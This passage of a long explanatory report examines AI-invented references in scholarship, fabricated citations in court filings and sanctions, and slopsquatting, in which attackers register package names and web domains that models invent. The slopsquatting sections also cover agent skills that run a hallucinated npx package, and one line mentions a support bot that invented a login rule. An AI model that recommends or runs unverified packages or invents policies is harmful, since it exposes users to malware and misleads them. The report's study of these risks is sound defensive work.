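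Both audits found a steep rise from the middle of 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days papers typically take from submission to publication. That delay would account for less than half of the 18 months, and preprints don't have to wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI search tools and AI research assistants are partly responsible, because they put citations together automatically.

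### Nature's estimate

In April 2026 Nature's news team published a third estimate, based on a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025. Grounded AI's checker ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists examined the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine, and the remaining 13 cases were unclear.

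If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly seven million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference:

65 ÷ 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

The true figure could be higher, because the journalists didn't examine a few hundred other publications the checker had marked as risky. But the estimate has no earlier baseline, and some of the 65 may have nothing to do with AI. *GhostCite* found that about 0.9% of papers at eight conferences from 2020 to 2024 already had an invalid citation, including some with badly wrong details. In 2025 the share was 1.6%.

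### Why the totals differ so widely

The totals measure different things, as the table shows.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Naddaf and Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | Four collections covering many fields, 2020 to 2025 | Sample from five large publishers, 2025 |
| What they counted | References that a program could not find in any of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles above the pre-2023 level | Publications with a reference that journalists could not find |
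| Total | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | 146,932 references in 2025 | More than 110,000 publications in 2025 |
| Main gap | References without a PubMed identifier | Fakes with real titles, or that several papers cite | Everything outside the 100 most suspicious publications |

Differences in period and coverage don't fully explain the gap. Topaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both studied PubMed Central, so their rates there are roughly comparable. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% works out at nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

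Most of this difference probably comes from the PubMed identifiers. A nonexistent article has no identifier, so Topaz and colleagues could catch a fake only if it was listed with another article's identifier. They excluded the 23% of references that had none. Many of those are websites, books and reports, but some are probably invented articles. If just over 1% of the excluded references were invented, that would be enough to explain the whole difference.

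Zhao and colleagues may also be counting some real works, such as articles whose titles a chatbot has reworded beyond recognition, or new kinds of source that the databases don't cover. The number in PubMed Central is therefore probably well above the Lancet figure, but how far above is uncertain. Smaller, hand-checked studies give rates closer to Nature's. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* reports that 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 computing education conference had at least one hallucinated reference, although computing may be worse affected than most fields.

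### Later authors and guideline writers

Once a journal has published an invented reference, other people can copy it. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. An author who looks up an invented title may therefore find an entry for it and conclude that the article exists, unless they try to open the article itself. Developers also train models on open collections of papers, so future models could learn some of these titles as if they were real.

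Some of the fakes may already have spread. Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay (2026) that other papers cite some of them and that they appear in systematic reviews, which gather the evidence on a medical question and often inform guidelines. In the University of Eastern Finland's announcement of the audit, his co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen warns that "errors can travel into patient care unnoticed".

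This is a reasonable worry, but Peltonen gives no example of an invented study changing a guideline. Reviewers who follow a strict method have to obtain each study and extract its results, which they can't do if the study doesn't exist. The danger is greater when someone relies on another paper's description of a study without looking for the original.

### Librarians and archivists

Librarians often have to check whether references exist because others didn't. A librarian named Waite got involved when a colleague could not find two references from an article about mental health after bowel surgery. She looked up the journal issues where they should have appeared and found different articles. She then searched for the rest and found that 12 of the article's 14 references did not exist, Retraction Watch reported.

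Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says staff there estimate that ChatGPT writes about 15% of the reference questions they receive by email (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). Some of those questions ask for items that don't exist. Archivists have the same problem, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some of the world's most used research archives, has warned people about invented journals and archive references. It said that programs like ChatGPT will give some answer "even when the historical sources are incomplete or silent" (quoted in Popular Science, *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*).

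Invented archive records are harder to rule out than invented articles. Waite could open the right issue of a journal and see that the article wasn't there. But an archive may hold the only copy of a letter, perhaps in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail. Falls said it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Her library plans to ask people whether a source came from AI and to limit how long its staff spend verifying such requests. The limit could also cut short searches for real records that are hard to find.

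### What the audits cannot show about individual authors

Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cite invented references tend to have published less. On arXiv, the last-named authors on such papers had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, and people writing alone or in small teams had higher rates of invented references. These are averages, and the method can't identify which of an author's unmatched references are invented, so the findings don't justify suspecting a particular junior researcher.

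The Lancet audit does identify individual references, but it doesn't show how they got into a paper. As Badalova and Mayr point out, neither study proves that a language model wrote any particular one. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) as possible causes. Two authors in their audit appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria, a pattern that suggests a paper mill more than a researcher using a chatbot.

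An unmatched reference may be real. The *GhostCite* team spent about a month checking 2,530 suspicious citations by hand and found that 1,301 were valid and another 490 referred to websites and other non-academic sources.

Confirming that a reference is fake doesn't show who added it or whether anyone tried to check it. ChatGPT helped find references for the dental paper that cited Cabanac. Brett Duane, a co-author, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently verified all its suggestions, and that a corrupted citation had slipped in by accident during drafting. The journal has since corrected the citation to refer to Cabanac's real paper. Without the drafts and the chat history, an outsider can't tell this kind of accident from a failure to check anything.

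## Do court sanctions reduce invented citations?

A judge can order a lawyer to explain an invented citation and punish the lawyer for it, whereas a journal editor often cannot find out how one got into a paper. Judges have done this publicly since *Mata* in 2023, so any effect on court filings should have begun to show. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes judges who now impose harsher sanctions because, in one court's words, "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

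### What Charlotin's database counts

Most claims about whether the problem is growing are based on *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The list includes decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, though some involve false quotations, misdescribed decisions or made-up evidence.

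The list misses some filings that contain fakes, because a filing appears there only if somebody notices the fake, a judge writes about it at some length, and Charlotin learns of the decision. He learns of some decisions from other people. He credits an outside contributor in 12 of 50 entries for decisions dated January 13 to 26, 2026, and ten of those 12 credits go to the same person.

### How fast the list has grown

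The Arizona outlet Cronkite News (2025) reported 486 decisions in late October 2025. Two months later, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the whole list in October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries.

| Date | Decisions on the list | Average added per day since the previous row |
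|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | 486 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 3.6 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

A running total like this would rise even if sanctions were working well, so the pace of additions matters more. Charlotin added decisions faster in 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace did not increase further during 2026.

Even the pace is hard to interpret, because Charlotin adds old decisions as well as new ones. Slightly later in October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) put the list at 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, but the list had only 712 entries at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older decisions after the year ended, so the figures for recent months are probably incomplete too.

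The number of US cases varies by list. Charlotin's list had 1,058 at the start of June 2026. UNC Law Library reports that on June 5, Lexis had labelled 889 US decisions as mentioning suspected AI fabrications and Westlaw had labelled 797.

### Countries, lawyers and sanctions

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions (68%), and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, counted 111 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations by March 2026. Canada has about an eighth of the US population, so its rate per person is similar, and the US total doesn't show that Americans are unusually careless.

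People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), almost the same shares as in October 2025 (58% and 40%). Lawyers have more to lose because they also risk professional discipline. If sanctions had made lawyers much more careful but hadn't changed what other people do, the lawyers' share should have fallen. But Liu and colleagues, who combined Charlotin's data with their own, report that the share of self-represented people has risen every year. That could mean that lawyers have become more careful, or only that more people without lawyers now use AI.

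Judges treat the two groups differently. The table sorts 48 of the 50 January entries by the outcome Charlotin recorded, omitting the entries for one prosecutor and one judge.

| Outcome | Self-represented people | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| No sanction recorded | 7 | 5 |
| Warning only | 14 | 2 |
| Payment | 2 | 2 |
| Some other order | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 18 |

Of the 30 self-represented people, 21 received a warning or nothing, compared with seven of the 18 lawyers. The other orders ranged from striking out a filing to referring a lawyer to the state bar. A court in California told a lawyer to have the firm's staff read the transcript of the hearing about the error. Some of these cases were still open, so heavier penalties may have followed.

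Payments are more common among US lawyers on the full list. Vaquill found a dollar amount for 158 of the 587 entries and a professional sanction for 116. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

### Which lawyers file them

Pfefferkorn downloaded the list's US entries on October 9, 2025, and kept the 114 that involved lawyers or paralegals. She then identified each lawyer's firm and client from the court orders and, where necessary, the dockets.

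The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. About 90% of these were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms with two to 25 lawyers (51), and two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%, and the rest didn't fit either category. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

The 90% figure doesn't show how much riskier small firms are. Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm were equally careless. To compare the risk, we would need to know how many briefs each kind of firm files and how many of those were written with AI's help. Large firms may also catch more invented citations before filing, because they have more people to check them.

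Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. These repeat cases are evidence that sanctions failed to deter the lawyers only if the later briefs came after the first sanction, because a lawyer can file several briefs with invented citations before any judge rules on the first.

Pfefferkorn suggests that awareness might spread if every court made lawyers declare that they understand AI can be wrong and every state bar required training on this. But she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and then file invented citations. Training doesn't always work either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Richard Rollo's firm in the *Leiske* case had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

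### Penalties in 2026

In one of the most serious cases of 2026, Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, used ChatGPT while appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave it a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained made-up police testimony and what New Mexico's Supreme Court called "wholly fabricated witnesses". On September 9 the court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

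The authoritative record for testimony is the trial transcript, so looking up the cited cases would not have exposed these witnesses. Aarons told Reuters that he hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts. At the hearing, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked whether he ever read or watched the news, since the problem was "an above-the-fold story every single day". If Aarons was telling the truth, three years of fines against other lawyers had not made him aware of the risk, and a larger fine for someone else might not have either.

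Other judges have ended the case or removed the lawyer from it. In New York, a federal judge ended a case to sanction a lawyer who had filed false AI citations. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, and noted that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Another federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute because of citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

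*Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that both sides in a Mississippi dispute cited nonexistent cases. The judge called it "an unusual scenario" and removed lawyers from the case. Courts often depend on the opponent to spot a fake, as in *Mata*, and that protection is much weaker when neither side checks its own sources.

As in *Mata* and *Fletcher*, judges often base the penalty on how the lawyer behaves after someone finds the fake. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they corrected the brief. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that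 depended on them, which the court called a cover-up. Leniency after an admission encourages lawyers to be honest once they are caught, but it also weakens their incentive to check citations before filing.

The fines alone are a weak incentive to check. Suppose a court notices one in ten briefs that contain a fake. About 27% of the US lawyer entries record a payment, and the median is $3,000, so a lawyer with a fake in a brief can expect to pay roughly

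0.10 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $81.

This leaves out the rare, very large awards. Checking 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which costs more than $81 for anyone who charges over about $120 an hour. Damage to a lawyer's reputation is probably a stronger incentive. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that lawyers sometimes still win because they were right on the law, but that their credibility is "in tatters".

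### Invented citations in judges' orders

Judges have also issued orders containing material invented by AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that 16 of the 1,345 entries on Charlotin's list by April 2026 involved judges.

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Neals's decision included quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to explain and published their replies that October. An intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's decision, a law clerk had used Perplexity on Wingate's, and both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a second clerk would now review every draft.

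Judges often sign orders that one of the parties has drafted, so a lawyer's invented citations can also end up in a court order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The wife pointed out the fake citations on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer.

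Charlotin lists a January 2026 case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, in which a judge used AI and four cited decisions were fabricated. He records no outcome.

Rule 11 doesn't cover judges' own orders. When an order contains an invented citation, the judge usually withdraws it or a higher court overturns it. Both depend on someone reading the order closely, and the losing side has the strongest reason to do so. If nobody does, an invented citation in an order may do more harm than one in a brief, since other lawyers can cite the order as authority.

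### Why a rising count doesn't prove that sanctions fail

The number of entries depends on several things besides how careful people are:

entries = filings written with AI × share containing a fake × share of those fakes that end up on the list.

Suppose that in one year people write 10,000 filings with AI, 2% of them contain a fake, and a quarter of those fakes end up on the list.

- First year: 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 50 entries

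Sanctions then make people twice as careful, but four times as many filings involve AI, and courts and researchers find half of the fakes.

- Second year: 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 200 entries

The number of entries has quadrupled even though sanctions halved the rate of fakes.

AI use has risen. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain the growth in US entries involving lawyers, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But the survey did not measure how much of their work the associates did with AI.

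More people are also suing without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyses about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025 and finds that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. In two groups of cases, 13.9% of later complaints not on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting, after an adjustment for how often older complaints showed the same signs. These complaints contained more citations than others and came disproportionately from people suing for the first time. Fines on other litigants are unlikely to deter someone who has never followed a court case.

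Changes in the models may have added to the number of fake citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the case name belonged to a different citation. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document. An equally careless lawyer could therefore have filed many more fakes in late 2025 than in mid-2024.

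Detection and reporting have improved too. By November 2025 The New York Times was writing about "vigilante lawyers" who expose AI errors in court filings, as Currier noted on a copyright blog. Opponents now know what to look for, and automatic checkers speed up the search.

The count could also fall without anyone becoming more careful. If fakes become so routine that judges deal with them in a footnote, fewer decisions will meet Charlotin's test, which requires more than a passing reference.

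### What would settle the question

A better test would start from a random sample of filings, including those nobody has challenged. Researchers would check every citation in briefs from before and after a new rule or a well-publicised sanction, and do the same over the same period in a court that had neither. For example, the share of briefs with an invented citation might fall from 1.0% to 0.9% under the rule while rising from 1.0% to 1.5% in the other court. If the two courts were otherwise similar, the rule would have cut the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, even though the rate in the first court fell by only 0.1 points.

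The samples would have to be large. If a rule cut the share of briefs with an invented citation from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Comparing two courts would take more briefs. Nobody knows the real share. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the documented US cases with roughly 200 million filings, but acknowledges that the case count misses fakes nobody noticed and that the filings include some written without AI.

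Software could do much of the first search for citation errors. Liu and colleagues tested several systems on excerpts from briefs, after adding errors to half of them. A GPT-5 system caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. People would have to check the flags, but the errors the software missed would matter less in a comparison if researchers used the same system throughout. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. The software found more than ten in briefs from 2012 to 2021.

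US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements, and many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. As another test, researchers could compare briefs filed before judges who have such an order with briefs filed before their colleagues who don't.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of invented citations before and after a court sanction or rule. The closest work is Ash's (2026) audit of court documents, *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, which opens with the question of what a careful check of a thousand recent documents would find. A single audit can show how common errors are, but not whether a sanction or rule reduced them.

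Florida's rule that cited authorities must exist took effect in June 2026, and filings from before then are still available for comparison. Texas has proposed a similar rule, so researchers could plan the same comparison there before any rule takes effect.

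## What happens when someone creates the thing a model invented

A court case that a model invented still won't exist next year, but anyone can publish a software package under an invented name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. A name that a model made up in April can therefore pass an existence check by June, and the installer will fetch whatever the name's new owner has uploaded. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) compare the risk to a car's navigation system directing a driver to an empty field after someone else has anticipated the mistake.

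### Lanyado's demonstrations

For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (June 2023), security researcher Bar Lanyado asked ChatGPT 428 common programming questions, and more than 120 of the answers included a package that did not exist. He noted that some of these packages might have existed once, since ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021. He then published a package under one of the missing names. When a simulated user asked ChatGPT a similar question, it recommended that name again, and installing the package ran Lanyado's code.

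For his next test, in December 2023, Lanyado uploaded an empty package called *huggingface-cli*, a name that models kept suggesting. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does have a command-line tool with that name, but programmers get it by installing a package with a different name. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Automatic scanners also download new packages, so he uploaded a second package under a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from them. By February 2024, the installation instructions for a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included a step to install his empty package, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

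Both the number of downloads and their cause are uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the total at more than 15,000 and notes that it is unclear whether AI-generated code led to them. Lanyado didn't publish the download count for his comparison package, so nobody can check how he accounted for downloads by scanners. People could also have made this mistake without a model, by assuming that the huggingface-cli tool comes in a package of the same name. The test shows that many people will install a package with a natural but incorrect name, though not how many of them got the name from a model.

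The word *slopsquatting* came later, in April 2025, when Seth Larson suggested it in a conversation about registries' logs of requests for missing packages. It spread from the social network Mastodon. The word combines "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, with the "squatting" in typosquatting, which means registering a misspelling of a popular name.

### How often someone claims an invented name

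The best evidence on this question comes from a list of invented package names that Churilov published by mistake. In his April 2026 test, five models together invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. Anyone who registered one of those 104 could reach users of four companies' models. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day he accidentally put it online, where it stayed public until November. He used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

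By November 7, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1.1%. One was among the 104 published names, and the other 24 were among the remaining 2,178. For those 24, the quickest registration came after 13 days, and the median was 89 days.

Before checking the registries, Churilov settled on a main comparison that matched published names by length and frequency with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

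This is evidence against a rush to claim published names, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If publication doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, for example, it could easily have produced this result. With groups of this size, the rate would have had to rise from 1% to about 10.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The interval for a looser comparison, between all 104 published names and all 2,178 others, extends to a rise of 4.2 points, nearly four times the ordinary rate. Few people may have seen the list anyway, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one outsider copied the repository. The result therefore doesn't show that publishing such a list is safe.

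Researchers and defenders also claim names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 24 packages with unpublished names, one carried malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was meant to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be from one to 23. The package with a published name was empty.

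On these figures, a simple lookup in November would still have caught almost 99% of the names that the models invented in April. There is no sign that attackers made this average misleading by choosing the names that models suggest most widely. Each of the 188 names in the main comparison came from four or five models, and the share registered was again about 1.1%.

Churilov also found at least 23 other package names that had been used for malware before the test and that models still suggested. He considers them natural targets for slopsquatting. The risk seems lower for the 13 on npm, because npm has put its own placeholder packages under those names. Socket judged that outsiders could not exploit a similar placeholder on Churilov's list. The ten malicious packages on PyPI are gone, and it is unclear whether PyPI would let someone reuse their names.

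These histories don't show that the original attackers got the names from a model. More than half of the 104 names that all five models invented differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Such a name is an easy mistake for a model, but it has also long been an obvious choice for an attacker hoping people will mistype the real name.

### Did attackers get the names from a model?

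The same doubt applies to much larger campaigns that security companies have described as slopsquatting. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads and named the campaign PhantomRaven. It said the attackers had chosen names that models invent. One of its examples was *unused-imports*, which resembles the real package *eslint-plugin-unused-imports*.

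The package was almost certainly dangerous. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, advises treating any computer that has it as fully compromised. But Koi Security published no model output that contained the name, and a hurried programmer could also produce it by leaving off the beginning of the real package's name. Aikido, another security company, more cautiously calls the package "potentially an intentional slopsquatting attack".

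Many other names on Koi Security's list contain a company's name, such as Airbnb or GitLab. Those names would suit tricking that company's programmers at least as well as exploiting models' mistakes.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced 88 more packages to the same source. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say the attacker chose one group of names expecting programmers to leave out a prefix when typing. Programmers could make that mistake and install the packages even if no model ever made it.

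In March 2026 the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj, denied any malicious intent, and claimed to have collected the data to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, possibly for a reward. Misal and Raj softened their language and wrote that no actual secrets or credentials seemed to have been taken, although Koi Security had described the theft of both. They still objected that the packages collected far more data than such a test needs and gave no sign of being research. More packages appeared as late as April, which makes the author's account harder to accept. Neither report shows that a model supplied the packages' names.

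The evidence is no better for a flood of malicious npm packages in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* blames slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the names appear to be "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated". The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researcher Paul McCarty making the same hedged statement. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* offers the simpler explanation that the attacker seems to have automatically combined a few recurring terms with other words. A short program can do that without a language model. An attacker who knew which names models invent would also have little reason to register hundreds of random ones.

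A plausible name is weak evidence that a package is legitimate, because most attackers want one. In a wider analysis of malicious packages, Sonatype found that adding a suffix to a real name accounted for 43.6% of the naming tactics it observed.

Better evidence would start with a record of a model suggesting the name before anyone had registered it. Churilov has such a record for one malicious package. A model invented the name in April, and someone later registered it with malware. The attacker may still have thought of the name independently. To show that someone was a victim of slopsquatting, investigators would also need evidence, such as a chat history, that a model recommended the package to the person who installed it.

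### Phantom domains

Anyone can also register an unused web domain, usually within minutes and for a small fee. *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what happens when models invent such domains. To draw out invented addresses, the researchers gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands. They collected 2.1 million different addresses.

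About 37% of the addresses led nowhere. Half of these were missing pages on real websites, and another 40% had an invented prefix in front of a real domain. Only the domain's owner can create either kind of address. The remaining 11%, or about 87,600 addresses, used a domain that nobody owned.

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 different unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with those figures because 87,600 addresses can't contain that many domains. Unit 42 may have counted some addresses as having a real domain when the domain was also invented. In one of its examples, the models put "admin" in front of a domain that didn't exist yet.

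The researchers put the unregistered domains on a watchlist. They report that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models produced them, though the cases they describe range from 23 to 51 days. On February 18, 2026, for example, the models invented a domain for a national postal service's app. On April 10, someone registered it and put up a site that copied the postal service's branding and offered a malicious Android app.

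So a model can name a domain weeks before a criminal uses it, but the criminal may have chosen the name independently. Several of the domains join a brand's name to a word such as "login" or "business", which is an old phishing technique. With about 250,000 guesses on a watchlist, some will match by chance. To rule out coincidence, Unit 42 would have to report how many of the watchlisted domains anyone registered, and how often criminals register equally plausible domains that the models did not produce.

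One of Unit 42's cases shows that criminals can find these names without a model's help. On April 1, 2025, someone registered a domain that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same name. One of the two models did not come out until June 2025. Unit 42 treats the match as proof that models and criminals converge on the same names. That is reasonable, but it weakens the other matches as evidence that models gave criminals the idea.

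In another case, recovered files show that the attacker used an AI coding assistant to write the code for a fake postal marketplace. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and Unit 42's researchers reached the site's domain through the same prediction by a language model, but it presents no evidence that the coding assistant suggested the domain.

Unit 42 also doesn't identify anyone whom a chatbot sent to one of these sites, so although the phishing was real, hallucination's part in it is unproven. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, nevertheless treats hallucination as having already caused the harm.

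Palo Alto Networks sells protection against phantom domains, so it has a commercial reason to present a coincidence as an attack. The article lists the relevant products before the results, and concludes that predicting invented domains and watching for their registration is the only defence that addresses the root of the problem. The company's watchlist could still be useful, because a new domain has no bad reputation for a filter to detect, and a few weeks' warning helps however the criminal chose the name.

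Threat databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses the models supplied, or about 0.6%, as malicious. The prompts were unusual, so ordinary users probably encounter malicious addresses at a different rate.

### Harmless versions

Sometimes the person who creates what a model invented means no harm. Adrian Holovaty helps run Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into something users can play and edit. In 2025 he noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed in plain text. ChatGPT's replies to them had included the false claim that Soundslice could play this tablature.

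Holovaty considered putting up a notice telling visitors to ignore ChatGPT, but Soundslice built the feature instead, as he explains in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025). 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls this "gaslight driven development". Holovaty was glad to help people but felt that the company had been forced into it, and he asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?"

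Users got the feature ChatGPT had told them about, and Soundslice's developers spent time building it. Soundslice could have refused, as the company behind Cursor did when it disowned the login rule its support bot had invented. Only Soundslice could have added the feature to its website.

Some inventions are recorded unintentionally. For example, a nonexistent paper can get an entry in Google Scholar because other works cite it. Nobody gains from the entry, and there is still no paper to read.

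### Open and closed records

Whether an outsider can make an invented artifact real depends on who controls that particular name, as the table shows.

| What the model invented | Who could make it real |
|---|---|
| An ordinary package name on PyPI or npm | Anyone, unless the registry blocks the name |
| An npm name that begins with an organisation's reserved prefix | That organisation |
| A .NET package name that begins with a reserved prefix, such as Microsoft's | The holder of the prefix |
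| A package for the Go language | Whoever controls the account or domain in its address |
| A web domain | Anyone who pays the registration fee |
| A page on an existing website | The website's owner |
| A journal article | The journal's publisher |
| A company's policy or feature | The company |
| A court decision | The court |

Even open registries don't let people register every name. Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on Churilov's original list. PyPI blocks certain names and treats some different spellings as the same name, which left 41 of the more than 100 Python names on the list available. Lanyado found that many of the Go and .NET packages that models invented were impossible for an attacker to claim. Two models that invent names equally often could therefore expose their users to very different risks, depending on which programming languages people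 ask about.

An outsider can't add an article to a journal, but could post a paper with an invented citation's title on a preprint site if the moderators allowed it. The citation would then pass a check that compared only titles, but not one that also compared the authors and the journal. Posting such a paper would take much more work than registering a package, for little gain.

Outsiders mostly cannot add cases to court reports. Westlaw and Lexis briefly included *Varghese*, the invented case from *Mata*, but that did not make it a real decision, and a lawyer could still have learned it was fake by asking the court that supposedly issued it. A programmer who looks up a slopsquatted package has no higher authority to ask, because the package really is in the registry.

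## Does it matter whether a person or a program acts?

A programmer who sees an unfamiliar package name in a chatbot's answer may stop to look up who published it. An agent can fetch and run the package within seconds, without anyone reading the name, which makes agents more dangerous when an attacker has registered a package under an invented name. But an agent can also search before it acts and read the error message when an installation fails, so it could catch invented names that a hurried person would miss.

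### react-codeshift

Programmers use tools to update old code automatically when a library changes. Two of these are *jscodeshift*, from Facebook, and *react-codemod*, from the team behind React, a popular library for building websites. A model blended their names into *react-codeshift*, which did not exist.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, security researcher Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to a public collection on GitHub. A skill is a file of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. At least two of these skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads a package from npm and runs it immediately. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the files.

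Other people then copied the collection. By January 14, 2026, the command was in 237 project repositories on GitHub. About 100 were copies that kept the file in its original place, and one person had put it in more than 30 of their own projects. Someone had translated the instructions into Japanese, and someone else had replaced npx with a rival tool but kept the invented name. That day Eriksen claimed the name on npm with an empty package so that no attacker could.

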